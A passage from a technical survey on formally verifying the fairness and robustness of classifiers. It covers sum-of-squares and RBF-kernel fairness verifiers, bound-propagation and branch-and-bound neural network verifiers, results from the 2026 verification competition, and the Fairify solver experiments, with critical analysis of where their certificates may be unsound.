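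The search for the σ's is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle approximately. John and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute the bound in polynomial time for a fixed degree, with an error on the order of 1/2ⁿ for n features. For 8 features, 1/2ⁿ is about 0.004. They add that even exact arithmetic cannot remove the error entirely, because the solution may be irrational. But the verifier certifies a classifier only when the bound is at least 0, and the true minimum does not exceed that threshold by any margin that could absorb an error.

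Solver errors can be worse than the theory suggests. *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies* (Kočvara, 2026) compared ordinary solvers with one that carries about four times as many digits. One test problem was to minimise (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²) with both variables between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0, and every exact sum-of-squares bound lies below it. The solver CSDP gave negative bounds up to the 29th step of refinement, then an invalid bound of +1.8 × 10⁻⁷ at the 30th. A verifier with a threshold of 0 would have rejected all the earlier bounds and accepted that one, reaching a true conclusion only by luck. On another problem, some solvers reported finding the optimum when their value was wrong.

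*In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018) argues that such results arise because the solver in effect changes the polynomial's coefficients slightly. In a fairness audit, the certificate would then be a proof about a slightly different model. Neither paper shows that the bounds from John and colleagues were wrong, because they used another solver, SDPA. An auditor who wanted certainty could ask for the σ's in rational numbers and check the equation exactly, as with the small example.

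The method also tests something stricter than fairness in decisions. It bounds the difference between the two scores, and with δ = 0 every pair can satisfy the bound only if similar people always get identical scores. The small lender whose scores always differed by 0.3 between groups, but whose decisions never did, would fail. Bounding the product of the scores would test the decisions instead, but would double the polynomial's degree.

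### RBF kernels and pairs of support vectors

A radial basis function (RBF) kernel makes each support vector the centre of a bell-shaped bump. The model computes

f(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where γ now sets how narrow the bumps are. Approving support vectors push the score up around them, and refusing ones push it down.

John and colleagues observe that if an applicant x′ has a score above some small ε, at least one approving support vector must contribute at least ε/M, where M is the number of support vectors. A vector's contribution shrinks with distance, so x′ must lie near that vector. By the same reasoning, an applicant x with a score below −ε must lie near some refusing vector. The verifier can therefore take every pair of one approving and one refusing vector, draw a box around each vector, and search only where the boxes overlap. There are at most M² pairs.

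Inside each overlap, the verifier minimises a simpler function in place of f(x) − f(x′). This function is the sum of the weighted squared distances from x′ to all the approving vectors and from x to all the refusing ones. Minimising it is a convex quadratic problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. The verifier then computes the real scores at the solution. If they have opposite signs and both exceed ε in absolute value, it returns a bias instance. If no overlap produces one, it reports the smallest difference it found as a lower bound for all valid pairs.

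That last step is wrong, because a difference measured at one point is only an upper bound on the minimum. The paper's supplement gives the full algorithm but no argument that the simpler function bounds the real one, and a model with four support vectors is a counterexample.

Let h be years in the current job, from 0 to 4, and a the protected attribute, 0 or 1. Only a may differ within a pair. Put approving support vectors at (h = 0, a = 1) and (h = 4, a = 0), and refusing ones at (h = 0, a = 0) and (h = 4, a = 1), all with weight 1 and with γ = 1. The scores are:

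| Years in job | Score at a = 0 | Score at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −0.63 |

The lender favours one group among new employees and the other among those with four years in the job. With ε = 10⁻⁸, each box reaches 4.45 in every direction, so every overlap contains the whole range of h. The sum of squared distances is smallest at the average position of the support vectors, h = 2, so every search ends there. Both scores are 0 at that point, so the verifier reports a lower bound of 0 and returns "no bias", although the true minimum is about −1.26.

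The RBF method is therefore a good way of looking for bias, but its certificates are not proofs. An earlier verifier for the same type of model, from Ranzato and Zanella's *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019), avoids this problem. It computes an interval guaranteed to contain every value that the kernel and its exponential can take over a whole region of inputs. The verifier may fail to reach a verdict if the intervals are too wide, but it cannot miss a violation. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the tool checks local robustness, so a fairness auditor would have to extend it to pairs of inputs.

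The cutoff ε raises a separate problem. John and colleagues chose 10⁻⁸ because they considered bias instances with feature values far below 10⁻³ to be of no interest, a choice they say they made "rather unilaterally". But an applicant with no tiny features can still have a tiny score if they are unlike everyone in the training data. With γ = 0.5 and 750 support vectors of weight 1 or less, the kernel terms together add less than 10⁻⁸ to the score of anyone more than about 7.1 units from every support vector. If one feature is a loan amount in whole currency units, an amount that differs from every support vector's by 8 is enough. The verifier disregards the decisions that the classifier still gives such applicants.

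### Results on 24 models

John and colleagues tested the verifiers on six models for each of four public datasets. The protected attributes were a combined sex and marital status field in German Credit (20 features), race in a reduced version of the Adult income data (8 features), ethnicity in Fraud Detection (9 features), and gender and ethnicity in Credit (10 features). These attributes could change freely, while all other features had to stay the same.

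Three of the six models used the protected attributes, and the other three were masked. In the code that John and colleagues released, masking sets the protected attributes to 0. The polynomial models had degree 2. The two RBF models differed in kernel width as well as masking, with a very wide kernel (γ = 0.0001) in the unmasked model and a narrow one (γ = 0.5) in the masked model. All runs used a machine with 32 processors.

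| Dataset | Linear | Linear, masked | Polynomial | Polynomial, masked | RBF, wide | RBF, narrow and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Bias, 226 s | Certified, 229 s | Certified, 78 min | Certified, 77 min | Bias, 9.5 s | Certified, 28 min |
| Adult | Bias, 47 s | Certified, 49 s | Undecided, 10 s | Undecided, 11 s | Bias, 115 s | Bias, 547 s |
| Fraud Detection | Bias, 0.2 s | Certified, 0.1 s | Undecided, 18 s | Undecided, 17 s | Bias, 16 s | Bias, 33 s |
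| Credit | Bias, 107 s | Certified, 79 s | Certified, 34 s | Certified, 32 s | Bias, 9 s | Certified, 389 s |

The verifiers certified ten models, found bias instances in ten others and left four polynomial models undecided. One bias instance from the linear Adult model was a 60-year-old married man with a bachelor's degree who worked eight hours a week in a professional job. The model predicted an income of at least $50,000 if his race was "White" and less if it was "Other".

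As the band argument predicts, all four unmasked linear models were biased and all four masked ones passed. A feature that is always 0 in training cannot affect the training predictions, and the logistic regression that John and colleagues used penalises large weights, so the feature's weight ends up at 0. The verifier's answers for the masked models are correct, but inspecting the models' weights would have given the same answers.

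The undecided polynomial models are more surprising, because two of them were masked. The kernel depends on xᵢ·x, the sum of the products of matching features. If every support vector has a 0 in the protected position, the score cannot depend on that position. The masked Adult and Fraud Detection models are therefore fair under the definition used. A proof also exists at degree 4, since the identity for x² − x′² extends to any polynomial of degree 2 whose two inputs agree in all the features that it uses. The verifier must have either stopped at too low a degree or computed a bound slightly below 0. The published results are consistent with both explanations, but a bound slightly below 0 is what one would expect when there is no slack.

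The unmasked polynomial models for German Credit and Credit pose the opposite problem, because the verifier certified them when it probably should not have. Their training data included the protected attributes, and training almost always gives such features at least a small effect. The method can prove a bound of 0 only if that effect is exactly zero everywhere. Testing decisions instead of scores would hardly help. Both models approve some people and refuse others, and the relaxed problem lets applicants vary continuously across the cutoff, so even a small effect should flip someone's decision, as with the linear models. Unless the models ignored the protected attributes completely, the most likely explanation is a solver error or a small tolerance that let a slightly negative bound count as 0.

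### A certificate that is probably false

The masked RBF models show why masking is not enough for every kind of model. An RBF kernel uses distance, and an applicant with protected code 2 is further from a support vector with code 0 than an otherwise identical applicant with code 0. Each support vector's contribution to the score therefore shrinks by the same factor, exp(−γ × 2²). This cannot change the sign of the contributions' sum, but scikit-learn, the software library that John and colleagues used for training, also adds a constant that does not shrink. If the contributions for code 0 add up to 1 and the constant is −0.5, the score at γ = 0.5 is 0.5 for code 0 and −0.36 for code 2.

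This explains how the verifier could find bias in the masked Adult and Fraud Detection models. It also undermines the search, because the paper's formula leaves out the constant. If the constant is positive, an applicant can be approved without being near any approving support vector. The verifier searches only near those vectors, so it can miss such applicants.

The published figures for the masked German Credit model allow a rough check of its certificate. The model classified every training example correctly but only 70 per cent of the test examples. Since 70 per cent of applicants in that dataset are good risks, this accuracy is the result of memorising the training data and approving everyone else. A model with very narrow bumps behaves this way because each training example lies outside almost all the others' bumps.

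There were 750 training examples, of which about 525 were good risks and 225 bad. Training caps each support vector's weight at 1 and makes the approving and refusing weights add up to the same total. If the bumps do not overlap, each refusing vector gets a weight of 1, each approving vector gets 225/525 = 0.43, and the constant comes out at 0.57. A person who matches a refused training example in everything except the protected attribute then gets these scores:

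| Protected code | Bump | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.43 | Refuse |
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.04 | Refuse |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.44 | Approve |

Changing the code from 1 to 2 would turn most of the refusals into approvals. This estimate assumes that the categories were coded as consecutive whole numbers and that nobody rescaled the features, which fits the paper's description of the data. If those assumptions hold, the verifier certified a biased model. Either it searched in the wrong places, or it left out this model's constant and so certified a formula that differs from the classifier in use.

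Six of the ten certificates are for masked linear and polynomial models, and inspecting the weights or support vectors confirms that they are correct. The other four, two for unmasked polynomial models and two for RBF models, lack a reliable proof. An auditor can check the ten bias instances directly, so those don't depend on such a proof.

### The comparison with random testing

John and colleagues ran Themis, Galhotra and colleagues' random testing tool, on all six German Credit models, using 50,000 samples for each. Themis found no bias in any of them, although the verifier had produced bias instances for both the unmasked linear model and the unmasked RBF model.

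They concluded that testing can take as long as verification or longer without finding anything. The times support this only for the unmasked RBF model, on which the verifier found bias in 9.5 seconds and Themis ran for four minutes without finding any. On the linear models, Themis took about half as long as the verifier, and on the polynomial models it finished in under two minutes while the verifier needed more than 75. The stronger evidence for verification is that it found violations that did not appear in 50,000 samples.

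It is harder to tell how rare those violations were. If one in 10,000 random applications had been a bias instance, the chance of finding none in 50,000 independent samples would have been less than 1 per cent. For the linear model, this means that either sex and marital status had very little effect on the score or almost all random applications scored far from the cutoff. Either way, the bias that the verifier found would affect few applications of the kind that Themis generated, though real applications may cluster nearer the cutoff than random ones.

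Random sampling is also the weakest form of testing to compare with. *Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (2022) reports that its low success rate led later researchers to build tools that search for discriminatory inputs. The first, Aequitas, searches in two phases. John and colleagues did not report comparing their method with such a tool, so their experiment does not show whether one would have found the same two biased models.

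## Certified robustness: bound propagation, branch and bound, and competition results

An auditor can check a linear model for bias by reading its weight on the protected attribute. This does not work for a neural network, where each feature affects the output through many neurons in several layers. Researchers built most neural network verifiers to prove local robustness, usually for image classifiers. Fairness verifiers use the same methods, because two similar applicants can be treated as a single input to a larger network made of two copies of the original.

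These verifiers work in stages. They start with a quick calculation of limits on the network's output, tighten the limits if they are too loose, and begin an exhaustive search only if that also fails. The early stages are sound but incomplete, and the search makes the whole procedure exact. (Randomised smoothing, another way to certify robustness, relies on sampling and gives only a probabilistic guarantee.)

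### Interval bounds

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for every neuron, one layer at a time. Its simplest form uses intervals. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit. To find the upper limit, it swaps the two. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. The calculation takes little more time than running the network.

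Interval bounds are correct but often far too wide, because an interval doesn't record how a value depends on the input. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. But each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, and subtracting the two ranges as if they were unrelated gives −1 to 1. The same thing happens when a fairness verifier compares two identical applicants in a double network. A verifier that uses only intervals can therefore be unable to decide whether a model is fair, even if the model never uses the protected attribute.

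Interval propagation loses information even without a ReLU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the results. The total is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval propagation bounds each intermediate value between −2 and 2, then adds those bounds to get a range of −4 to 4 for the total. This overestimate can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

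### Linear bounds

CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, reduce this problem by writing each limit as a formula in the network's inputs. In the last example, (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) simplifies to 2x₁, so the limits are exact.

A ReLU is not linear, so these methods enclose it between two straight lines. If a neuron's input s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

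for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Such a neuron is unstable, meaning that it may be active for some inputs and inactive for others. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is already linear over the whole region and needs no relaxation.

To bound the output from below, the verifier starts at the last layer and works backwards. It replaces each unstable neuron with its linear lower bound if the neuron's coefficient is positive, and with its linear upper bound if the coefficient is negative. When it reaches the first layer, only the inputs remain in the formula, and it sets each input to the allowed value that makes the formula smallest.

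For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the upper line is (x + 1)/2, so the difference is at least

λx − (x + 1)/2 = (λ − ½)x − ½.

CROWN and DeepPoly usually set λ to 0 or 1. Either choice gives a lower bound of −1, which is no better than interval bound propagation. With λ = ½, the x terms cancel and the bound rises to −½.

α-CROWN looks for such slopes automatically. It treats the slope of each unstable neuron as an adjustable number and uses gradient ascent to raise the lower limit on the output. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop at any point without risking a false certificate.

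### Splitting neurons

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem in two, with the neuron's input at least 0 in one subproblem and at most 0 in the other. In the earlier single-neuron example, one split is enough to show that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0. In a larger network, the verifier computes new bounds for both subproblems, discards those it can certify and splits the rest again.

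Each split adds a condition on the inputs, which the verifier has to take into account when it computes new bounds. Suppose s = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. In the subproblem where s ≥ 0, the neuron's output is s, which is never negative. But if the verifier ignores the condition and minimises s over all the original inputs, it gets −2.

One remedy is to solve a linear program for every subproblem, but this is slow. β-CROWN instead subtracts βs, with β ≥ 0, from the quantity it is minimising, which here is s. Since s ≥ 0 in this subproblem, s − βs is never greater than s there, so a lower bound on s − βs is also a lower bound on s. With β = 1, the expression is 0 everywhere, and the bound rises from −2 to 0.

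The verifier adjusts β and the slopes together by gradient ascent. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of subproblems at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these steps.

Some verifiers split the input domain instead of the neurons. PyRAT splits the domain for small networks and the neurons for larger ones. Splitting the domain works best when there are few input features, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of features.

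A verifier must also search for violations, since a relaxation cannot prove that one exists. Most use projected gradient descent, which starts from an allowed input, repeatedly changes it in the direction that brings the network closer to a wrong answer, and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. Li and colleagues point out that the search often gets stuck at an input that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall.

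The verifier E-Globe encodes each unstable neuron exactly for a general-purpose solver. It writes the neuron's input as p − q and its output as p, and requires p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and pq = 0. The last condition forces either p or q to be 0, so p always equals the ReLU's output. The solver can still fail to find the true worst case, but each solution shows which neurons are active in the worst case found so far, and E-Globe uses this pattern to choose its next split.

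### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

No choice of slope, and no other convex relaxation that treats the two neurons separately, can raise the lower bound on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) above −½. A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The graph of the ReLU includes (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so any convex set that contains the graph also contains (0, ½), the midpoint of the first and last. In the relaxed problem, one copy can therefore output 0 and the other ½ for the same applicant, which gives a difference of −½.

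Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a limit of this kind applies to a large family of verifiers, including CROWN. They also used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds possible within the family, and found them not much better than the bounds existing verifiers produced.

A verifier can get past the limit by relaxing several neurons together. The two neurons in the example have the same input, so a joint relaxation can require their outputs to be equal, which makes the difference exactly 0. PRIMA relaxes groups of neurons jointly in this way. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Mao and colleagues that even joint relaxations cannot settle every problem without splitting.

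Xu and colleagues compared several methods on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They used 100 correctly classified images per network and allowed up to 2,000 seconds for each image. The table gives the number of images certified for three of the six networks. "5 × 50" means five layers of 50 neurons.

| Method | 5 × 50 | 6 × 100 | 9 × 200 | Mean time, 9 × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
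| DeepPoly | 14 | 32 | 38 | 14 s |
| α-CROWN | 24 | 41 | 47 | 4 s |
| PRIMA | 71 | 80 | 79 | 886 s |
| Incomplete-LayerABS | 74 | 84 | 86 | 603 s |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound (complete) | 47 | 51 | 59 | 830 s |
| LayerABS (complete) | 75 | 82 | 75 | 777 s |

PRIMA certified 1.7 to 3 times as many images as α-CROWN on these networks, but took minutes per image instead of seconds. Incomplete-LayerABS, one of Xu and colleagues' verifiers, did slightly better than PRIMA in less time. It relaxes the early layers and treats the last three exactly, using binary variables for the unstable neurons.

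Xu and colleagues reduce the number of binary variables by writing ReLU(s) as (s + |s|)/2. If |s| has a positive weight in the quantity being minimised, the solver can replace it with a variable t constrained by t ≥ s and t ≥ −s. Minimising pushes t down to exactly |s|, so no binary variable is needed. If the weight is negative, minimising pushes t up, and the binary variable is still necessary. The saving applies only to the last layer of the part of the network the solver is handling. This change alone, without any relaxation, made an exact solver 10 to 34 per cent faster on the problems it finished.

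On the largest network, the incomplete version of LayerABS certified 86 images and the complete version only 75. The incomplete version stopped any calculation that reached 30 seconds. The complete version had no such limit, because stopping early would have made it incomplete, so it could use the full 2,000 seconds allowed on a few hard calculations. An exact method with a deadline may therefore certify fewer images than an incomplete one.

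The result for β-CROWN probably understates its ability. β-CROWN found no violations in any of the six networks, although LayerABS found 12 in the smallest, so the run may not have included a proper search for violations. The competition version of α,β-CROWN also uses an exact solver on small networks, but Xu and colleagues tested only branch and bound.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on the same problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that it won again in 2025, when seven verifiers took part to the end. The 2026 competition had thirteen verifiers and 3,373 problems in its main track, divided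 into 24 benchmarks.

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct certificate or a real violation, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores 0 if it leaves the problem undecided. It gets no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100.

One wrong answer cancels out fifteen correct ones, so a verifier gains points on average only if its chance of being right exceeds 150/160, or about 94 per cent. This discourages guessing but does not require proof. A team that was right 95 per cent of the time would still gain an average of 2 points per answer, though one false certificate in twenty could be unacceptable to an auditor.

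The organisers also cannot penalise a false certificate unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples inputs, searches for the network's highest and lowest outputs, and certifies the property if those outputs satisfy it. Its developer calls these certificates "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, SobolBox issued 115 certificates without a penalty and scored 84 out of 100.

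Another benchmark used vision transformers, a more complicated type of image classifier. The verifier ACT certified all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN certified 123. The team that proposed the benchmark had removed most problems with known violations, so other verifiers had little chance of exposing a false certificate. Certifying all 200 problems therefore does not establish that ACT's answers are all correct, though they may be.

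Ladner and colleagues give these results for the main track:

| Place | Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Properties refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
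| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the problems. Most of the 56 points that it missed came from the transformer benchmark, where ACT's 200 certificates reduced its rescaled score to 61.5. Another 17 came from a benchmark on which it gave one wrong answer.

An AI system wrote most or all of Vibecheck, the second-place verifier. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University describe it as "vibe-coded", or built by instructing an AI. They used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code for two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines a GPU branch-and-bound method that its developers call "maybe new" with established techniques, including exact solvers and linear bounds with adjustable slopes.

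Vibecheck settled 56 fewer problems than the winner and received no penalties. Bak's earlier verifier nnenum, which won the first competition in 2020, came eleventh. Bak also co-authored the competition report. The result shows that, with an AI's help, two people can now take two months to build a verifier close to the state of the art. The lack of penalties is weaker evidence that Vibecheck's certificates are sound, for the reasons above.

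SuperSimple, a baseline verifier designed by Konstantin Kaulen, does no exhaustive search. It tries projected gradient descent, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops. It refuted 85 per cent as many properties as the winner but proved only 27 per cent as many. On the 60 difficult image problems described earlier, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 11 violations, but α,β-CROWN also certified 27 problems and SuperSimple certified none.

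These proportions depend on how the organisers and proposers chose the problems. For one set of image classifiers, the proposers removed every problem that plain CROWN could certify, and SuperSimple proved none of the rest. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. So an auditor may get most of the available certificates from a method that uses little compute if the network is easy enough to verify. For harder networks, exhaustive search mainly adds certificates, since simpler methods already find most of the violations.

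### The cost of completeness

In Kaulen's experiment with 60,000 robustness questions, the exact verifier, α,β-CROWN, reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994. It used about 35 days of computing time on those questions alone without answering any of them.

The timeout rate depended on a network's width as well as its training target. The highest rate was 14.33 per cent, for a wide version of the classifier trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel, which was more than twice the narrow version's rate. For the 8/255 target, extra width made almost no difference.

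Timeouts can leave too many images undecided to tell which of two models is more robust. For the 2/255 target, α,β-CROWN proved that the wide classifier was both correct and robust on 60.28 per cent of the test images. If the classifier were also robust on every image that timed out, the true figure would be 74.61 per cent. For the narrow classifier, the range is 66.04 to 72.62 per cent. The narrow classifier has more certificates, but the wide one may still be more robust.

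Longer time limits would narrow these ranges, but nobody can tell in advance by how much. When Xu and colleagues raised their limit from 2,000 to 20,000 seconds for seven hard problems, an ordinary exact solver finished all seven, in times ranging from about 54 minutes to more than four hours. That wait may be acceptable for one problem, but an auditor with 3,000 such problems would need many machines or have to leave some undecided.

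### Larger networks

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it, because how much the inputs may vary, how the network was trained and which operations it uses also matter. The following results are for α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition.

| Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
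| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The transformers are among the smallest of these networks, yet they had the lowest success rate. The people who proposed the transformer problems had filtered out easy ones, and transformer operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger, but some of its 18 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The results therefore show only that a verifier can certify some properties of a network with 138 million parameters.

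Progress is clearest on the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. Early verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

On larger networks, a verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons has about 4 gigabytes of weights, and computing linear bounds requires more large matrices. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways to split the memory load between GPUs.

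Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the calculations across GPUs. With two GPUs, it cut the peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks it had to use interval bounds for some neurons. For a six-layer network, the output bounds differed from those of ordinary CROWN by more than 700. They were still sound, but too loose to be very useful.

The other method stores part of each layer's weights on each GPU and reassembles the full layer just before using it. It produces bounds that are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used it to complete an exact proof for one of the larger CIFAR-100 classifiers. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, and neither method solves that problem. All the experiments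 used two GPUs, so they don't show how well the methods work with many.

A verifier can also save memory by dividing the network itself. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al.) presents CoVeNN, which splits one verification problem into a sequence of smaller ones. CoVeNN picks a candidate range for the values at an intermediate layer. It must then prove that the first part of the network always stays within this range, and that the second part has the desired property for every value in it. If the range is too wide for the second proof, CoVeNN narrows it. Of 140 properties across seven networks, CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many as other leading verifiers.

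### From one input to the whole domain

Most of these results would not help an auditor certify global fairness, even those for large networks. A local robustness certificate covers small changes to one input, but a change of race or sex may move the protected attribute all the way from 0 to 1. The auditor can adapt the region by letting the protected attribute take any value and fixing everything else, but the certificate then shows only that the model treats one applicant fairly.

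Certifying many applicants does not certify the rest. The small lender from earlier, with a weight of 0.6 on the protected attribute, is biased only at h = 2. A verifier could certify each applicant with any other value of h, so an audit of past applications might certify all of them if none had h = 2.

To cover the whole domain with small regions, the auditor would need 10²⁰ of them for 20 features, each divided into ten ranges. Robustness certificates would also fail for any region that contains both approved and refused applicants, so the verifier still has to compare pairs.

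Until 2026, the competition's standard format had no direct way to describe a property that involves several runs of a network. The new version has one, and a new benchmark tests whether collision-avoidance networks are monotonic, which involves comparing two inputs. α,β-CROWN found violations in all 50 problems.

Another benchmark, cersyve, tests global properties of a single input. Its networks predict whether a controlled system, such as a vehicle, will stay safe, and the verifier has to prove this for every state within fixed limits. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 problems, proving six properties and refuting six. SuperSimple found the six violations but proved none of the other six properties, so the proofs depended on splitting. The networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than VGG-16.

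## Experiments with exact solvers on neural network fairness

Several research groups have used exact solvers to test global fairness in small networks that predict income, credit risk or reoffending. The solvers found many instances of bias but certified very few networks as fair.

### Two copies in one formula

To check whether a network discriminates by race, the verifier writes the network down twice, once for applicant x and once for applicant x′. It then asks the solver for values that meet four conditions:

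- Every feature of x and x′ lies within its allowed range.
- x and x′ agree on every unprotected feature.
- x and x′ differ in race.
- One applicant scores above the cutoff and the other below it.

If the formula represents the network and the valid inputs exactly, any values that satisfy it are an instance of bias, and a proof that no such values exist certifies that there are no such instances.

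The formula also has to describe each neuron. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver handles a mixture of logic and arithmetic, so it accepts the ReLU's two cases directly, but a mixed-integer solver needs linear conditions. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) follows E-Globe in writing a neuron's input as p − q and its output as p, but replaces E-Globe's condition pq = 0 with a binary variable z. When z is 1, p must be 0, and when z is 0, q must be 0.

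Many classifiers end with a sigmoid, which converts the score into a probability. These solvers cannot represent a sigmoid exactly, so Biswas and Rajan have the solver check only whether the score is positive, which is true exactly when the probability exceeds one half.

When an audit covers several protected attributes, the third condition should require at least one of them to differ, as it does in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025). The definition in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* requires all of them to differ, so it would miss two applicants who differ only in race. However, the paper's experiments test one attribute at a time.

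### Fairify

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a website where people share data-analysis code, and the rest came from earlier research. Eight predict whether a bank's customers will open a term deposit, five predict credit risk from the German Credit data, and twelve predict income from the Adult data. In the main experiment, the protected attribute was age for the term-deposit networks, sex for the credit networks, and race for the income networks.

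They first gave the two-copy formula to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, with a limit of 30 hours per network. It settled one of the 25. Splitting the domain into pieces did not help by itself, because each piece still involved the whole network. Their verifier, Fairify, therefore also shrinks the network:

1. It splits the domain into pieces that limit each feature to a narrow range, such as ages 80 to 89. This gives 510 pieces for the bank data, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult.
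2. For each piece, it uses interval bounds and small solver queries to find neurons that are always inactive, and removes them. This "sound pruning" cannot change any decision within the piece.
3. It gives Z3 the two-copy formula for the smaller network, with a limit of 100 seconds.
4. If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify removes more neurons that merely seem to be inactive and lets Z3 try for another 100 seconds.

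To certify the whole network, Fairify has to certify every piece.

In one piece of the Adult data, sound pruning removed 86 per cent of a network's 71 neurons, and Z3 found a bias instance in 21 seconds. The instance was a pair of 89-year-olds who each worked 59 hours a week. Such people are rare, but the formula limits each feature separately and so allows any combination of values within the limits. The limits come from the training data, so a certificate would not cover an applicant whose values fall outside them.

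With 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violations in 19 of the 25, certified none, and left six undecided. The table shows six of the networks.

| Dataset | Neurons | Pieces tried | With a violation | Certified | Undecided | Share of all pieces settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 35 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 | 100% |
| German Credit | 24 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 | 100% |
| German Credit | 138 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1.49% |
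| Adult | 12 | 741 | 399 | 342 | 0 | 4.63% |
| Adult | 121 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.04% |
| Adult | 221 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0% |

Fairify tried 3,020 pieces across all 25 networks. It certified 1,735, found violations in 1,151 and left 134 undecided. But for 15 of the networks, including all twelve Adult networks, it settled less than 5 per cent of all the pieces. For the Adult network with 121 neurons, each piece took an average of 128 seconds, so trying all 16,000 would take about 24 days. Fairify left more than half of the pieces it tried for that network undecided.

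Biswas and Rajan describe the 19 networks as "verified", which is correct in the sense that Fairify determined whether each one is individually fair, but it does not mean that the networks passed. The German Credit network with 24 neurons came closest to passing. Fairify certified 199 of its 201 pieces but found violations in the other two, so the network is not individually fair.

Fairify ran again on the six undecided networks for an hour each, with smaller pieces and 200 seconds per solver call. It found violations in three and left the other three undecided. The smaller pieces could make a certificate false, though the violations would still hold. The published splitting algorithm leaves a feature whole only if the query gives it a tolerance, so with pieces ten units wide it would also split age, the protected attribute in the bank data. The solver would then never compare a 30-year-old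 with a 60-year-old.

Biswas and Rajan also ran four other queries on each network. In two, people counted as similar even if they differed in one more feature, such as marital status. The other two covered only a particular group, such as people with a bachelor's degree or doctorate. Of these 100 runs, 86 found a violation, 14 were undecided, and none produced a certificate.

### Certificates for a pruned network

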